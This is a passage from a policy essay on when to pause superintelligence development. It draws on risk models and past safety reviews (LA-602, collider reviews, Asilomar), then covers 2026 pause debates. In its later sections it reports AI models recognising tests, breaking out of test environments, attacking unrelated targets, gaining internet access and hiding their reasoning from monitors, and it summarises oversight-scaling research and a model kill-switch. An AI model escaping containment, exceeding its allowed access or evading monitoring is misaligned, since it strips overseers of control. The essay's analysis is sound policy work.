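Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% for people whose risk aversion is 2. Longer lives make much more difference, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Bostrom's conclusions also rest mainly on longer lives. The case for accepting a large risk is therefore much weaker if less capable AI, or ordinary medicine, could slow ageing without a superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a medical breakthrough would justify waiting longer.

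Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he notes that their view could justify more caution. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best in certain cases.

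### When only building can settle the question

If people can learn what a superintelligence is like only by creating it, as Bess wrote of human-level machines, the usual argument from option value fails. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Gollier and colleagues make a similar assumption. If nothing can be learned or improved by waiting, q is 0 and waiting just costs the developer 5. The rules then give these answers:

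| Rule | What to do if waiting teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Build now if the odds are good enough, otherwise never |
| Maximin | Never build, unless not building could end just as badly, in which case the rule gives no answer |
| Proof of safety before building | Never build |
| Bostrom's simplest model | Launch now if the risk is below 97%, or below about 44% with a 3% discount rate |
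| Jones's second model | Build if the risk is below a limit, which runs from 1.9% to 57% in the cases above |

None of these rules supports a pause, so anyone who still wants one needs another reason, such as giving society time to prepare for the result.

The developer may be able to build a weaker version first. Suppose it gains her nothing and loses her 100 if the AI is the bad kind. Her average loss is then 5, the same as from waiting a year. If the weaker version has more than a 10% chance of revealing what the full one would do, she should build it before deciding. This is the best argument for developing AI in small steps, but it requires the weaker system to behave like the stronger one, and a dangerous AI might misbehave only once it is powerful enough to succeed.

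Bostrom's plan of building the full system and pausing before launch avoids that difficulty, because researchers would study the actual machine. But they would have to keep a finished superintelligence contained while they studied it. If they can, the pause has real option value, because building the system is still reversible. Otherwise, building it is the irreversible step, and the pause comes too late.

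## How the question was decided before earlier experiments and in 2026

Scientists have had to settle a question like step 5 several times, because the worst conceivable result was too bad to discover by running the experiment. In the best-known cases, they studied the danger first and then went ahead.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe checked the idea and soon concluded that such a chain reaction was extremely unlikely.

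Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) set out the full analysis in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The reaction can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, so they calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculated a safety factor, the ratio of the rate at which burning air would lose energy to the rate at which fusion would produce it. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The paper deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses far more readily than anyone expected, and the factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, a temperature that only a bomb far larger than any then planned could produce. The paper still called further work "highly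 desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so the decision to go ahead with the test rested on earlier, rougher calculations. A few scientific leaders made that decision in secret during a war, and no independent body checked their work. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of those leaders, would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there was ever such a chance.

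The atmosphere did not ignite, but a later bomb test showed how such calculations can fail. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it produced more fuel for the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. An error of that size would have exceeded LA-602's narrowest safety margin, though not the much wider one at the temperatures of a 1945 bomb.

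### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island for smashing gold nuclei together, might destroy the Earth. Some feared it might create a black hole or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. The fear physicists took most seriously was that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

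The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied partly on theory, since a dangerous strangelet would need several unlikely properties at once. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei at comparable energies.

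A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used similar evidence to put the risk below 2 in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected, in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), that this sounds safer than it is. With six billion people alive, the limit allows for an expected 120 deaths:

6,000,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 120.

Kent argued that matching ordinary policy on radiation hazards would require a yearly risk no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵. His objection applied to the cosmic-ray limits on their own. The RHIC reviewers also had theoretical arguments, which they thought ruled out a disaster completely.

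CERN commissioned its own reviews before starting the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. According to the last of them, cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC research programmes would. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it would pass straight through the planet, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) resolved this problem by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and have survived for a very long time.

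The laboratories chose the reviewers, most of whom were particle physicists with an interest in the answer. But unlike the bomb's designers, the reviewers published their arguments, so outsiders such as Kent could challenge them. Opponents sued in Hawaii and applied to the European Court of Human Rights, but no court stopped the LHC. Both machines have run without a disaster. That is weak evidence that the reviews were sound, since an experiment with a 1% chance of destroying the world would probably have caused no disaster either.

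### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists had much less information with which to calculate the risk. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

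About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had no theory that could predict how dangerous a new combination of genes would be, so they sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each kind to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. For the riskier kinds, they also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They deferred the most dangerous experiments.

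In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. The agency relaxed the rules a few years later, as researchers gained experience and tests showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. Human insulin made by altered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

Asilomar is the best example of a pause that proved useful by keeping options open, because biologists learned about the danger from small, contained experiments and could then change the rules. Conditions were favourable because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and nobody was yet making a fortune from it. Critics complained that the scientists had regulated themselves and had kept biological weapons off the agenda.

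### How far to trust a tiny number

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is the risk only if the calculation is sound. The theory behind it may be wrong, the model may leave something out, as Castle Bravo's designers did, or somebody may have slipped in the arithmetic. The full chance of disaster is

P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound).

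Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1 billion chance of destroying the world if its safety review is sound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the review is unsound. The table shows how the overall chance depends on confidence in the review.

| Chance that the review is unsound | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
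| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If one such review in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the risk is about a thousand times the calculated figure. Checking the calculation to more decimal places doesn't change this. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions helps a great deal. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. The collider reviews were strong because they combined two such arguments, one from particle theory and one from astronomical evidence.

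The chance of disaster if the review is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. For a far-fetched fear, it may be tiny even without any review. The same reasoning also weakens alarming calculations. If someone calculates a 90% chance of disaster, but their argument has only a 50% chance of being sound and the chance of disaster is 5% if it is unsound, the overall chance is 47.5%.

### Whether AI has an equivalent

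LA-602 analyzed one possible mechanism for disaster, using a well-tested theory of how hot gas loses energy. The collider reviews could also draw on evidence from billions of years of natural collisions. AI has many possible routes to disaster, and no superintelligence has ever arisen in nature. The nearest precedent is the evolution of humans, which went badly for many other species, but one case is too few for an estimate.

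AI researchers also lack a satisfactory theory of how a model will extend what it learned in training to new situations (generalisation), according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes large training runs as experiments and admits that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He doubts that anyone will develop such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI.

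In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how likely oversight is to fail. They treated it as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and measured both sides' ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They estimated that an overseer facing an AI rated 400 points higher would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game, and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, including one that involved hiding a flaw in computer code. They proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI.

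Unlike most estimates of AI risk, this is a calculation with stated assumptions that others can check. But it depends on the assumption that success in small games predicts success in controlling a superintelligence. No theory or natural record supports that assumption the way physics supported LA-602.

Ord and colleagues' formula shows how good a safety argument for a superintelligence would have to be. Suppose a developer calculated a one-in-a-million risk, but there was a 10% chance that the argument was unsound and a 5% chance of disaster if it was (the lower of the two medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers). The overall risk would be about 1 in 200, or 5,000 times the calculated figure. Present practice is closer to Asilomar, in that precautions increase with the estimated danger. But some AI models have recognised tests or looked for a way out of the laboratory, which bacteria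 can't do.

### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, explicitly citing unpredictability and the lack of reliable control. None of the leading laboratories paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the idea made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares using them for this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a pause would have given researchers little information for later decisions.

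The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, of October 2025, went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported the project. Neither condition mentions prediction. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists mass unemployment, lost freedom and the erosion of human control among the signatories' reasons.

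A scientific consensus is a weaker requirement than the complete certainty Bess once demanded, and the LHC would probably have met it. The first nuclear test would have failed the second condition, because the public didn't know the bomb existed. The statement doesn't specify who would judge either condition or how small the remaining risk must be.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked for something similar, again citing the risk of losing control, along with a shortage of time. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. If each generation passed on small faults to the next, people might eventually lose control. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or briefly pause the most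 advanced work, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up.

Anthropic did not stop work itself, but said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and there would have to be rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN that the industry had a gas pedal and no brake.

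In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for anyone to write good rules against them. That uncertainty was a reason to be cautious about regulation, so Anthropic supported only disclosure requirements. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory testing, with a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

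On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. Their reasons are that nobody knows how much automation will speed up progress, and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities will outrun people's power "to understand or control the resulting systems".

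The statement isn't a call for anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by then, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

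Nate Soares of MIRI thought it far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. The comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but it leaves out the possibility that halting one AI project would encourage a rival to build a more dangerous system.

### Two pauses and a month of statements

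In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped a wider range of work, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

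The September pause was a response to a failure of containment, so the reason for it was lack of control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that takes 100 actions a second could still take 3,500 in that time.

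Between the two pauses, Pachocki came closer than anyone else in the industry to the argument from unpredictability. He wrote on 6 September that it can be hard to be sure how a model will act in situations unlike its training. He also reported that OpenAI's main safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable as models got better at manipulating their reasoning and at working without writing it down. So he asserted something like steps 1, 2 and 3 for systems only slightly ahead of today's. He concluded that no laboratory could responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he would not stop development, partly because he thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI.

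Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on 12 September with two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that the agents in OpenAI's July breach had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this forecast on an observed failure, so his case doesn't rest on ignorance.

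Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) calls the proposal a request for a pause, but Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. He thought researchers could use the time better than in 2023, because current models show many of the faults they need to study.

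The government's response was milder than the companies' language. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

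In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Five months earlier, Amodei's company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

### China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Axios notes that openly available Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones, and Amodei himself insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Vinge raised the same objection to a ban years earlier, but it hardly applies to short pauses. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, which is short compared with a lead of a few months.

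In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in AI models would bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, nobody should assume the United States would still control it. This matters to anyone who accepts step 3, because a country gains nothing by winning a race to build a machine it can't control. Both governments would then have a reason to stop, provided each believed the danger was real and could check on the other.

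The difficult part of a slowdown is verifying it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a verified slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but concedes that such verification systems took decades to build. So far the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

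### Motives

A slowdown could also suit the companies that ask for it. Futurism points out that a freeze in June would have preserved Anthropic's lead. It also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought the company had shown only "faster coding", under full human control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe the call for a slowdown was genuine. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

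Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern comes second to his business, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to fail. If a company's new recruits earn $400,000 a year and the evaluator at the next desk earns a fifth of that, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job there. Bank supervisors can do similar work because a government backs them and can impose fines.

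A speaker's interests don't make his warning false, and the companies have at least as strong an interest in downplaying the danger. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI. Self-interest is a better reason to distrust the details of a remedy than to dismiss the danger. The collider reviews had a similar weakness, but outsiders could check the physics, whereas only the companies can see much of the evidence about unreleased AI models.

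### Stopping without being told to

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Instead of requiring official approval, he would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Liability works for ordinary accidents, but it can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

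The companies answer that one of them stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic says this "would change who the front-runner is". The companies also say that some agreements among competitors may be illegal without government support. Yet on 4 September 2026, the legislators who sponsored three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026).

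The answer is a good one for a year-long pause, during which a company could lose its position. It is weaker for precautions that take days or weeks, as OpenAI's pauses did, or for withholding a particular model. Quartz reports that Anthropic had earlier weakened a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, citing a political climate that favoured competitiveness over precaution. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The *Statement on Superintelligence* reverses the burden of proof and would forbid the work until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.
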